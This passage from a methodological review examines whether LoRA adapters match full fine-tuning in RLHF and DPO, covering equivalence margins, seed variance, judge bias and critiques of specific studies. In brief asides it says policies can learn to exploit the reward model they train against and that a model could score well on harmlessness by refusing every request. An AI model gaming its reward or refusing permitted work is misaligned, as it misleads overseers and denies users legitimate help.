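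The margin has to be set before the data are seen. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested ten pairs of language models for equal loss. Five pairs passed at a margin of 0.02 and all ten passed at 0.03, so anyone choosing between those margins afterwards could have reported either result.

The margin also needs a reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) allowed 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this was about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) allowed 5 points between models in the same group because the gap to another group was 30 to 48 points. For preference training, the obvious basis for a margin is the gain from the training itself. Sun and colleagues' PPO run gained 10.5 points over the SFT model. With a 3-point margin, an adapter could lose more than a quarter of a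 gain that size and still count as a match. Requiring it to keep 90% of the gain would mean a margin of about 1 point.

If a paper states no margin, a reader can calculate the tightest margin its data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this margin for its own data. For a difference between two models, it is the size of the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, that comes to 4.9 points, nearly half the gain from PPO.

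### How many prompts a match takes

Suppose the two models are truly equal and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of showing it. The number of prompts needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,v}{\delta^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. The 1.282 comes from splitting the 20% chance of failure between the two ends of the interval. For two independent win rates near 50%, $v$ is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. A margin of 0.03 then gives about 4,800 prompts per model, six times as many as AlpacaEval has.

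In a head-to-head comparison without ties, each prompt produces one verdict with a variance of 0.25, which halves the number of prompts needed. The table gives the results for these and other designs.

| Design | Margin | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each model against a third, on separate prompts | 3 points | 4,800 per model |
| The same, if the true gap is 1 point | 3 points | 7,700 per model |
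| The same, showing only that the adapter is no worse | 3 points | 3,400 per model |
| The same as the first row, with a stricter margin | 1 point | 43,000 per model |
| Head-to-head, no ties | 3 points | 2,400 |
| Head-to-head, 30% ties counted as half a win | 3 points | 1,700 |

The head-to-head margin applies to the distance from 50%, so a win rate from 47% to 53% would count as a match. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is about as strict as allowing a 3-point gap between the two models' win rates against a third model of similar strength. If the third model is much stronger, the same gap reflects a larger difference between the two models. For example, if they beat it 10% and 13% of the time, the weaker one would be expected to win about 43% of their head-to-head comparisons.

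Pairing by prompt can also reduce the number. If both models answer the same prompts, some prompts will be hard for both, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. Miller gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts. An experimenter needs the verdict on every prompt to compute it, and two published averages are not enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) shows what happens otherwise. It kept results for individual items but did not link them across conditions, which ruled out a paired test, so its equivalence claim rests on the averages of three runs per condition.

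The correlation stays well below 1 even for identical models, because each response is partly random. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success on a prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12, and the variance from sampling one response is 1/6 on average. Two identical models share only the variance between prompts, so their correlation is 1/3, which reduces the 4,800 prompts to about 3,200. Sampling four responses per prompt from each model quarters the remaining variance and reduces the number to about 800. A benchmark the size of AlpacaEval could then just about support a 3-point claim, with four times as many responses to judge. The reduction is smaller if the two models do well on different prompts.

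Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, is a poor substitute. This removes the randomness from sampling, but Miller shows that in a similar example it also rounds each prompt's chance of success to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between prompts.

Responses to the same prompt, or the two turns of an MT-Bench question, tend to succeed or fail together, so an analysis has to treat them as one cluster. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that ignoring this clustering made the standard error a third of its correct size. In an equivalence test, a standard error that is too small leads to false findings that a small update matches a full one. The problem may be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical evaluation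 pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

### What repeated training runs add

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise comparison of two particular models, but comparing two training methods also requires accounting for the random seed, which sets things like the order of the data and an adapter's starting values. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* trained one configuration with two seeds and got losses that differed by 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.021. The difference is statistically significant even though both runs used the same method, and it is more than half of the strict margin of 0.02.

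Suppose win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from the seeds alone, however many prompts the experimenter uses. Its 90% interval would extend at least 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so one run per method could never show a match within 3 points. Five runs per method would reduce the standard deviation from seeds to 0.95 points. The test needs a total standard error of at most 1.03 points for 80% power, so even five runs leave little room for other sources of error.

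Experimenters also have to estimate the variation between seeds, and three seeds give a rough estimate. With three paired runs, a 90% interval therefore uses 2.92 times the standard error, instead of the 1.645 that would apply if the variation were known. *Hierarchical Alignment* used three seeds to compare DPO losses but generated responses from only one, so its intervals for response quality leave out variation between training runs.

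### Conditions of a fair comparison

A narrow interval is of little use if the training favored one method. Both methods should start from the same checkpoint and train on the same preference pairs the same number of times. A full fine-tuning score taken from another paper rarely meets these conditions.

Each method also needs its own search for a learning rate, and perhaps for $\beta$, since the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning are far apart. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied the best online DPO settings for their 8-billion-parameter model to their 70-billion-parameter one, and the larger model's coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3. A lower learning rate with a larger $\beta$ avoided the drop. Since settings can fail to transfer between model sizes, there is little reason to assume they transfer between training methods.

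The adapter and full fine-tuning should be tuned over the same number of settings. Suppose an experimenter tries ten settings for the adapter and two for full fine-tuning, all of them equally good, and reports the best score for each method. If the scores have independent standard errors of 1.8 points, the adapter's reported score will be 2.7 points too high on average and full fine-tuning's 1.0 point too high, so the adapter will appear 1.7 points better by chance. Choosing the settings on separate data removes this bias, but the larger search is still more likely to find a good setting.

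The comparison also depends on which metric is used to choose each method's settings. Xu and colleagues ran 60 combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size for DPO on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model. The ten best had averages over 16 benchmarks within half a point of each other, but their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 31.4% to 44.4%. The combination with the best average scored 37.7% on AlpacaEval. If one method's settings were chosen for the average and the other's for AlpacaEval, identical methods could appear nearly seven points apart on AlpacaEval.

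Xu and colleagues held six benchmarks out of their development choices, so only the scores on those six are free of selection. A final training stage for the 8-billion-parameter model slightly raised the average on the development benchmarks, from 54.8% to 55.0%, but slightly lowered the average on the held-out ones, from 52.6% to 51.7%.

Finally, the two models should be compared at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Reward usually rises at first as a model moves away from the reference, so a model that has moved further may score higher only because it has trained longer. Using the same $\beta$ doesn't prevent this, since the two methods may approach the optimum at different speeds.

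Full fine-tuning might end with a reward of 2.0 at a KL of 10, and the adapter with 1.8 at a KL of 6. If an earlier checkpoint of the full run also had a reward of 1.8 at a KL of 6, the adapter is at an earlier point on the same reward-KL curve and may only need more steps. If the full run's checkpoint at a KL of 6 had a reward of 1.95 instead, the adapter gets less reward for the same amount of change. Final rewards alone can't distinguish these two cases. Equal final rewards can also hide a difference if one model needed twice the KL to reach them.

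The most informative comparison plots reward against KL for many checkpoints and values of $\beta$, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO and PPO. The reward should come from a judge or reward model not used in training, because a policy can learn to exploit the one it was trained on.

### How judges mislead

Measurement noise makes it easier to claim that a small update has matched a full one, because it can hide a real difference between the models. In most experiments, noise makes the claimed effect harder to find. Suppose people prefer the fully tuned model on 56% of prompts, and the judge model agrees with them 70% of the time, which is about the rate Zheng and colleagues found for models of similar strength. If the judge's mistakes are random, it will prefer the fully tuned model on only 52.4% of prompts. The measured lead over an even split is then 2.4 points instead of 6, which falls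 within a 3-point margin for equivalence.

Recent language-model judges still often disagree with people when comparing two similar models. *Hierarchical Alignment* compared the verdicts of DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5 with the majority verdict of three people (first response, second response or tie) for responses from two adapter layouts of the same model. The judges' verdicts matched the human majority on 40.0% and 49.2% of prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, and on 58.3% and 65.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Picking one of the three verdicts at random would give 33%. The people read Chinese translations, which may have lowered the agreement, and they did not agree closely with each other. But a typical adapter study also compares two similar models whose responses differ little.

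Biases can do more damage than noise because they favor one side, but their effect depends on the design of the comparison. If the judge favors whichever answer comes first, and each model is compared with the same third opponent in the same order, both win rates shift in the same direction and the difference between them changes little. If the two models are compared directly, the bias favors one of them unless the judge evaluates each pair in both orders.

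A judge's preference for longer responses doesn't cancel out when two models are compared, because training changes response length. Xu and colleagues started from the same 70-billion-parameter checkpoint and compared DPO on a fixed dataset with online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses to learn from. Averaged over all benchmarks, fixed-dataset DPO scored 56.1% and online DPO scored 55.5%. On the judged chat benchmarks, however, fixed-dataset DPO scored 39.5% with an average of 501 tokens per response, while online DPO scored 24.2% with an average of 231. The longer responses may well have been better, but readers can't tell how much of the 15-point gap is due to length. If a study doesn't report response lengths, readers can't see that length might explain part of a gap like this.

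Style is harder to correct for. The hard section of RM-Bench, a test of judges, measures whether they put substance before style. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B chose the right answer in that section 67.9% of the time when asked to grade helpfulness and 80.4% when asked to grade truthfulness. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller judge, reached 80.9% on helpfulness. The verdict on the same two responses can therefore depend on which judge is used and what it is asked to grade.

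The Apertus report also has scores that can't be compared because they come from different judges. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B as the AlpacaEval judge in some of their evaluations and GPT-4.1 in others, and they warn readers not to compare the two sets. The released models appear in both sets.

| Released model | AlpacaEval, Llama-3.3-70B as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
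| Apertus 1.5 8B | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 67.2% | 59.4% |

The judge is probably the main cause of these gaps, although the scores come from separate evaluation runs that may have differed in other ways. The gap is 4.5 points for one model and 7.8 for the other, so subtracting a constant would not convert one judge's scores into the other's. An adapter scored by one judge and a fully tuned model scored by the other could appear to match when they don't.

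Even a new version of the same judge can change the result. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Changing the version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, though some of this turnover would occur if the same version scored them twice. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific rationale for each. A judge that scored chat responses this way would rate almost any two models as equal. This might not happen with chat responses, since it did not happen when the same model scored code review.

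An experimenter can test the judge by giving it a comparison with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where a sound measurement should find no difference. It builds on a study by Kaplan (2026) that also included comparisons with a known difference. In preference training, the fully tuned model should be clearly better than the SFT model. If the judge can't tell those two apart, its failure to find a difference between the adapter and full fine-tuning is very weak evidence that they match.

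### A checklist for "matches full fine-tuning with x% of the parameters"

1. Did the same team train both models, from the same checkpoint and on the same preference pairs?
2. How many settings did they try for each method, and did they choose among them on data separate from the test?
3. What margin did they set in advance, and how large is it compared with the gain over the SFT model?
4. Does the 90% interval for the difference lie inside that margin? If the paper gives no interval, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for each win rate gives a first estimate.
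5. How many training runs per method does the interval cover?
6. Do the two models have similar KL divergence and response length?
7. Did one version of one judge, with one set of instructions, score both models, and in both orders if they met head-to-head?
8. Can that judge distinguish the fully tuned model from the SFT model?
9. Does the paper report every benchmark the team ran? *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for the number of comparisons across the whole set, since a match on one benchmark out of five may be the one that came out well by chance.

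## Adapters in reward models and reinforcement learning

In RLHF, researchers can put an adapter on the reward model, the policy, the value model or all three. Reward models are the easiest to compare because their accuracy on held-out preference pairs doesn't depend on a judge. Policy scores usually come from a judge, and they also depend on how long each policy trained.

Sidahmed and colleagues made the broadest early comparison. They used three sizes of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google language model, which they call XXS, XS and S. They also used Gemini Pro, which processes images as well as text. Their adapters covered every attention projection and left the feed-forward layers frozen. The adapters held less than 0.1% of the parameters for text tasks and less than 0.2% for tasks with images. The comparison used six datasets.

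| Task | Data | Score for a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 42,000 response pairs from Anthropic with crowdworkers' choices | Share of responses that the judge calls harmless |
| Helpfulness | 385,563 examples from Reddit, where the preferred comment got more votes without being visible for longer | Win rate |
| Reddit summaries | 92,000 pairs of summaries with human choices | Win rate |
| Message summaries | 11,932 chat conversations for training | Win rate |
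| Phone control | About 13,000 demonstrations of tasks in Android apps | Share of actions that the judge calls correct |
| Visual questions | Questions about images with human answers | Accuracy compared with the SFT model |

### Reward models

Sidahmed and colleagues tried the same five learning rates for full fine-tuning and LoRA on two tasks, harmlessness and Reddit summaries. The best rate for full fine-tuning was $10^{-5}$ on both tasks, while the best for LoRA was $2\times10^{-4}$ on harmlessness and $10^{-4}$ on summaries. LoRA's best rates were therefore 20 and 10 times higher, which is close to the ratios in other studies, so neither method seems to have had a badly chosen rate. The table shows the accuracy of reward models based on PaLM 2 S.

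| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 76.6% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 75.0% | 81.3% | 77.0% | 92.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 79.1% | 81.6% | 77.3% | 92.0% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 78.7% | 82.2% | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 76.0% | 80.9% | 77.2% | 90.8% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning at some ranks on harmlessness and Reddit summaries, but did worse at every rank on the other two tasks. The harmlessness results look noisy, because rank 8 scored four points higher than rank 16 even though a rank-16 adapter can represent everything a rank-8 adapter can. Chance or tuning probably explains that difference, so the gaps of one to three points between LoRA and full fine-tuning on this task are weak evidence that either method is better.

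The helpfulness data allow a more precise comparison because the validation and test splits each have about 18,400 examples. The best adapter scored one point below full fine-tuning. If the accuracies come from one of these splits, the 90% interval for that gap is 0.4 to 1.6 points, so full fine-tuning probably did better on these pairs, but the two models are equivalent within a margin of two points. The interval does not include variation between training runs. The rank-1 adapter scored 2.3 points below full fine-tuning.

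Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that LoRA gets closer to full fine-tuning as the model grows. Their reward model results only partly support this. On Reddit summaries, the rank-4 adapter was 2.2 points behind full fine-tuning on XXS, 1.3 behind on XS and 1.0 ahead on S. On phone control, however, it went from 1.4 points ahead on XXS to 1.9 behind on S. On Gemini Pro, adapters at all five ranks from 1 to 32 were 0.6 to 1.2 points behind.

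Equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that two reward models are equally good to train against. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning searches for responses that score highly, including odd ones that no rater has seen. Sidahmed and colleagues trained all the policies for each dataset against the same fixed reward model. This isolates the effect of the policy's adapter, but it doesn't compare a pipeline that uses adapters throughout with a fully trained one.

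### Policies

The policies trained with a version of REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of responses that score better than a value model expected. The opponent for the win rates was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 S. The scores for the S model were:

| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87.0% | 73.2% | 81.6% |
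| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7% | 58.3% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 73.9% | 84.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| SFT only | 75.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.7% |

The SFT scores make it possible to calculate how much of the gain from reinforcement learning each adapter kept. At rank 16, LoRA kept 99% of the gain on Reddit summaries and 87% on helpfulness. At rank 1, it kept only 61% on helpfulness. The loss was larger with Gemini Pro, where full fine-tuning raised accuracy on visual questions by 5.5 points, rank 32 by 3.9 and the lower ranks by 2.5 to 3.1. LoRA therefore kept between 45% and 71% of that gain, which is hard to call a match for full fine-tuning.

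The results for smaller models are more mixed. Each cell below gives the score for full fine-tuning, then for LoRA at rank 16.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XS | 96.1 / 97.4 | 53.5 / 52.5 | 77.7 / 79.5 | 64.3 / 65.5 | 52.4 / 69.4 |
| XXS | 96.6 / 96.6 | 5.9 / 5.6 | 48.4 / 31.7 | 33.7 / 31.7 | 11.7 / 14.6 |

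On Reddit summaries, the smallest model scored 31.7% with LoRA, 16.7 points lower than with full fine-tuning. The SFT model scored 16.0%, so LoRA kept less than half of the gain from full fine-tuning. Sidahmed and colleagues say LoRA falls "marginally short" at this size, which understates the gap. However, 31.7% also appears in the next column, for message summaries, so one of the two figures could be a copying error. On message summaries, LoRA kept about 90% of the gain for the smallest model. Most of the evidence that small models need larger updates in reinforcement learning therefore comes from the single Reddit result.

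### How well the Google study supports a match

The study's main results table compares one full run on each task with a LoRA score chosen from several ranks. For policies, the chosen score is always the best one, which comes from rank 1 for harmlessness, rank 32 for visual questions, and rank 16 for the rest. Most of the reward-model scores come from rank 4. The table's 91.8% for phone control doesn't appear at any rank in the detailed results.

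Choosing the best rank after testing can create an apparent lead. The message-summary test set has 500 conversations, so a win rate near 74% has a standard error of about 2 points. If four equally good adapters had independent errors of this size, the best of them would score about 2 points too high on average. The bias is probably smaller here because the adapters answered the same prompts, so their errors are not fully independent, but it could still account for much of LoRA's 2.3-point lead on that task. Even without this bias, the 90% interval for the lead runs from about −2 to +7 points, so the result would not establish a match within 3 points.

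The paper is also inconsistent about rank. According to its text, policies do better as the rank increases, but according to a table caption, performance doesn't vary significantly with rank. The scores are mixed. Rank 16 was the best of the four on every task for the S model except harmlessness, where it was the worst. Phone control was the only task that improved with each increase in rank, from 77.7% at rank 1, no better than SFT, to 86.4% at rank 16. Rank 16 would be a safer choice than rank 1 for someone who has to pick in advance, and it would need little extra compute or memory.

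LoRA looks best on phone control, but the comparison may be unfair to full fine-tuning. On the XS model, LoRA led by 17 points. Full fine-tuning can make any change an adapter can, so a lead this large suggests that the full run had poor settings or learned to exploit the reward model. On the XXS model, reinforcement learning made the policies worse at the task, with both methods ending below the SFT model's 24.3%.

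The policies' learning rates are another weakness. Sidahmed and colleagues searched for separate rates when training reward models, but they give only one rate per task for policies on summaries and visual questions. If both methods used that rate, at least one of them was probably poorly tuned. The rate for visual questions was only $10^{-8}$. Adapters normally need a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the low rate could explain why LoRA gained less on that task. If so, the study underestimates LoRA there.

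In the study's 50-sample check, the judge agreed with people 77.2% of the time for summaries (95% interval roughly 66% to 89%) and 90.7% for harmlessness. Sidahmed and colleagues report no figure for helpfulness. For helpfulness, the judge was asked which answer Reddit readers were more likely to upvote. Upvotes are related to helpfulness, but readers also upvote answers for humor and popular opinions.

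Harmlessness is the least useful measure for comparing the two methods. Every policy scored between 96.1% and 98.2%, including those based on the smallest model, which leaves little room for a difference between the methods. The judge's labels also differed from people's on about 9% of responses, more than the 2% to 4% it labeled harmful. A model could also score well by refusing every request.

The study gives good evidence that an adapter on attention alone can capture most of the benefit of RLHF on a sufficiently large model. Its most convincing result is on Reddit summaries, 86.5% against 87.0%. The evidence that the adapter matches full training is weaker for helpfulness, and the results on visual questions contradict it.

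### Measured memory and speed

Adapters saved much more memory and time when training reward models than when training policies. With adapters, PaLM 2 reward models needed 43% to 56% of the peak memory of full fine-tuning and trained 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast. For Gemini Pro, peak memory was 74% of that for full fine-tuning, and training was 1.15 times as fast. In reinforcement learning, adapters needed 74% to 80% of the memory across the six datasets, and training was 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast. Changing the rank made little difference to memory or speed.

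LoRA sped up reinforcement learning less than reward model training because reinforcement learning also requires generating responses, scoring them, and computing their probabilities under the reference model. LoRA doesn't speed up any of these steps. The speed measurements for policies include them all, whereas those for reward models cover only the learning step.

Reduced arithmetic explains only part of the 1.9-times speed-up. LoRA removes at most a third of the multiplications in training, which would make it at most 1.5 times as fast. The rest probably comes from moving far fewer gradients between chips and updating far fewer parameters. Sidahmed and colleagues found that both methods needed a similar number of steps, so the faster steps shortened the whole run.

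### The LLaMA-7B result and its baseline

Sun and colleagues had a less controlled comparison. Full PPO training of LLaMA-7B with their software needed eight 80-gigabyte GPUs and they had only two, so they used a published model as the baseline and matched what they could. Their LoRA model and the published one started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained against the same reward model with the same form of KL penalty. They also re-evaluated the published model with their own pool of judges. This was useful because a public leaderboard had recently changed that model's score from 46.6% to 49.25%, a change more than three times the 0.8-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

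The LoRA model trained for 100 steps, which took about 10 hours, while the published model trained for the equivalent of 40. The extra training did not necessarily give LoRA an advantage, because both models were stopped near their best scores. The published model's developers chose its stopping point by win rate and reported that performance peaked between the equivalents of 40 and 160 steps. Sun and colleagues chose 100 steps because most of their win rates leveled off after that. However, the comparison doesn't show that LoRA learns as much per step.

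Sun and colleagues trained three LoRA models and report an average of 47.5 ± 0.2. The small standard error reflects variation between these runs, but not the much larger uncertainty from using only 805 prompts. There is only one fully tuned model, so the comparison doesn't measure variation between full-tuning runs.

The 16.7 million trained parameters that Sun and colleagues report appear to cover two adapters, one for the policy and one for the value model. Under their stated setup, the two adapters have 16,777,216 parameters in total, and the value model's output layer, which they trained in full, adds 4,096. The sum is 16.78 million, which matches their figure if they truncated it instead of rounding. On this reading, their 0.2% is the number of trained parameters in two models divided by the size of one.

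In their 2026 survey of LoRA, Li and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that LoRA can match or slightly outperform full fine-tuning in RLHF. Because the baseline was taken from other work and the 90% interval extends past 3 points in both directions, the experiment supports the more modest claim that an adapter with 8.4 million parameters was enough for PPO to raise LLaMA-7B's win rate by about 10 points over SFT.

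### Training without a KL penalty

Sun and colleagues also found that removing the KL penalty did not lower the LoRA model's win rate, which was 48.2% without the penalty and 47.5% with the standard one. A penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures each model's distance from the average of the two, had the highest win rate at 49.8%. These differences are small for 805 prompts, and the highest score is the best of seven configurations, so the ranking of penalties is uncertain.

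They conjecture that LoRA itself may prevent training from moving the policy far enough to do harm, because most parameters stay frozen, including the entire feed-forward part. If this is right, LoRA would have an advantage over full fine-tuning besides needing fewer computing resources.

Sun and colleagues' own measurements complicate this conjecture. By step 180, the KL divergence without a penalty was about six times as large as with the ordinary KL penalty, so LoRA did not stop the model from drifting. Despite this drift, the win rate stayed between 47% and 49%. Win rates were highest at a divergence of 0.05 to 0.12 per token and fell significantly beyond that range. The ordinary penalty was also weak ($\beta = 0.02$), and PPO separately limits the size of each update. Sun and colleagues point out that testing their conjecture requires full fine-tuning without a penalty, which they did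 not have the resources to run.

Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, compared low-rank adapters (LoRA) with full fine-tuning by training Gemma-3-1B on grade-school mathematics with checkable answers. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and favors those with above-average reward, so it needs no value model. Full fine-tuning collapsed to a reward of zero without a KL penalty and reached 3.0 with it. A rank-16 adapter reached just under 4.0 with or without the penalty. Divergence stayed about ten times lower in the LoRA runs than in the full fine-tuning runs.

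They then varied the rank from 4 to 128 on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In all three, the divergence grew with the rank, and ranks of 64 or more gave roughly ten times the divergence of ranks up to 16. Accuracy changed little. Removing the penalty shortened training by 5% to 11% on average, going by the run times in the paper. (Its text gives 7% to 20%, which seems to be the saving in minutes.)

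Rottman and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation, based on a one-layer model trained to classify inputs. They bound the divergence by

$$\mathrm{KL}\le \mu e^{\mu},\qquad \mu=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\|B_0\|\,\|\Delta A\|+\|A_0\|\,\|\Delta B\|\big),$$

where $k$ is the width of the input, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes from training. The norm $\|M\|$ is the most that a matrix $M$ can stretch any vector. If the norms stay the same, quadrupling the rank doubles $\mu$, which allows the model to drift further.

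The factor $\sqrt{r}$ does not explain much, however. It enters because the proof replaces the norm of an update with a larger quantity, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which can be up to $\sqrt{r}$ times as large. The proof doesn't need this step, since $\|Mv\|\le\|M\|\,\|v\|$ by definition at any rank. Without the step, rank still affects the bound through the size of the random starting matrices, but only weakly. In a 2,048-wide layer, going from rank 4 to rank 128 multiplies the corresponding factor in the paper's final bound by about 1.4, far less than the tenfold increase in the experiments.

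The learning rate may explain more. Rottman and colleagues kept it at $5\times10^{-6}$ for every rank, and their derivation leaves out the usual $1/r$ scaling of the adapter. If the experiments used the same scaling factor at every rank, a higher rank meant a larger effective step, which alone would increase the divergence. They also used this learning rate for full fine-tuning, which may have affected the comparison with LoRA. It was five times the rate Hugging Face used for full fine-tuning in its SmolLM3 runs, and half the rate it used for LoRA. The full run may therefore have collapsed because of its learning rate.

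Each setting also had a single run of 300 steps, and the reward came from a program that cannot be exploited in the ways a reward model can. A developer who drops the penalty in RLHF should still measure the divergence during training. Dropping the penalty also saves little memory with adapters, because software can switch the adapter off and use the same frozen weights as the reference model.

### A comparison with rubric-based rewards

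Recent work often replaces the trained reward model with a judge that grades each response during training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did this for medical questions in *Judging the Judges*. For each question, the judge received a list of criteria (a rubric) and gave the response one overall rating. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 100 steps, using 64 responses per step and no KL penalty. Their rank-32 adapters covered the attention and feed-forward layers. Given the model's dimensions, that comes to about 66 million parameters, or 1.6% of the total.

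They tested the models on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The untrained model scored 0.266.

| Source of the reward in training | Full | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, ignoring responses on which they strongly disagree | 0.330 | 0.295 |

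With the best reward, LoRA achieved less than half the gain of full fine-tuning. The gap was 0.035, with a 90% interval of about 0.012 to 0.058, so the sampling of prompts is unlikely to explain it. However, each score seems to come from one training run, so variation between runs might explain it.

LoRA also produced much shorter responses. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, they averaged 1,629 characters, compared with 3,869 after full fine-tuning and 1,610 before any training. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest LoRA as a way to limit the growth in length that training with a judge tends to cause. However, full fine-tuning with an explicit length penalty did better, scoring 0.314 with an average of 1,815 characters.

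The apparent tie in the first row is doubtful because of a limit on response length. Liu and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens in the 1,000-prompt test but allowed 8,192 in their main test, on 3,931 prompts. The fully tuned model from the first row scored 0.339 in the main test, while the untrained model scored 0.257, slightly less than before. A model trained with another judge, gpt-oss-120b, went from 0.208 to 0.322, and 97% of its responses had reached 4,000 characters in the smaller test. The shorter limit thus seems to have lowered the fully tuned models' scores by leaving answers unfinished. Only 1.4% of the LoRA model's responses reached 4,000 characters, so a higher limit would probably have helped it little. Full fine-tuning may have had a clear lead with all three rewards, although some of that lead could come from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

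### Capacity or tuning

Liu and colleagues suggest that the adapter's capacity limited its performance, because its score was the same with all three rewards. If the adapter were too small to learn more from the better rewards, improving the reward would not raise its score.

Insufficient training would produce the same pattern and seems the more likely cause. Both methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, although LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also note that the LoRA run with GPT-4o-mini's reward learned more slowly. Its responses stayed almost exactly as long as the untrained model's, as expected if training had hardly changed the model. The adapter was also larger, as a share of the model, than those in the Google study, where training less than 0.1% of the parameters kept most of the gain on text tasks. Results from rank-1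 adapters trained with verifiable rewards also support this explanation.

In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full fine-tuning first led LoRA by 2 points, but better learning rates closed the gap. A second set of 15 runs per method changed only the learning rates, using the best ones from a later search. LoRA then scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the two were equivalent within a margin of 1 point. The standard deviation between LoRA runs also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points.

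Undertraining may not fully explain the short responses. Sun and colleagues gave their adapter a large $\alpha$ and trained it for 2.5 times as many steps as the published model, but its biographies were still shorter, averaging 171 tokens against 248. Removing the KL penalty raised LoRA's average to 218, so the difference in length depends partly on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

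Liu and colleagues could separate the two explanations by raising LoRA's learning rate to around $5\times10^{-5}$ and training until the reward levels off. If the scores for the three rewards then began to differ, capacity would not be the limit. If they stayed at 0.295 across a range of learning rates and rose only with a higher rank, the adapter would be too small.

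## Direct preference optimization with adapters or a few layers

DPO needs no reward model, so comparing an adapter with full training involves fewer parts that can go wrong. However, few researchers seem to have published such a comparison with chat scores. Most other evidence comes from experiments that used only adapters or from tasks with right and wrong answers.

### LoRA and full training on the same pairs

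The most useful comparison comes from Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat dialogues to make an SFT model, then trained that model with DPO in four ways, each using one pass through UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs based on AI feedback. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was again the judge.

| Training | Parameters trained (millions) | Trainable fraction | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Time |
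|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 7,264 | 100% | 25.20% | 45.5% | 8.21 | 3 h 35 min |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 | 4.2% | 24.97% | 42.5% | 8.42 | 1 h 50 min |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 | 0.26% | 22.04% | 41.5% | 8.16 | 1 h 50 min |
| One added layer | 222 | 3.1% | 25.74% | 45.1% | 8.21 | 50 min |
| SFT only | none | 0% | 5.42% | 8.3% | 7.43 | |

The parameter counts fit the model's dimensions if "million" means $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. In that case, the LoRA counts match adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix, so poor placement doesn't explain LoRA's lower scores on Arena-Hard.

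The full run in this table wasn't the best one. Zhu and colleagues also give scores for each method at two learning rates and two values of $\beta$. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates:

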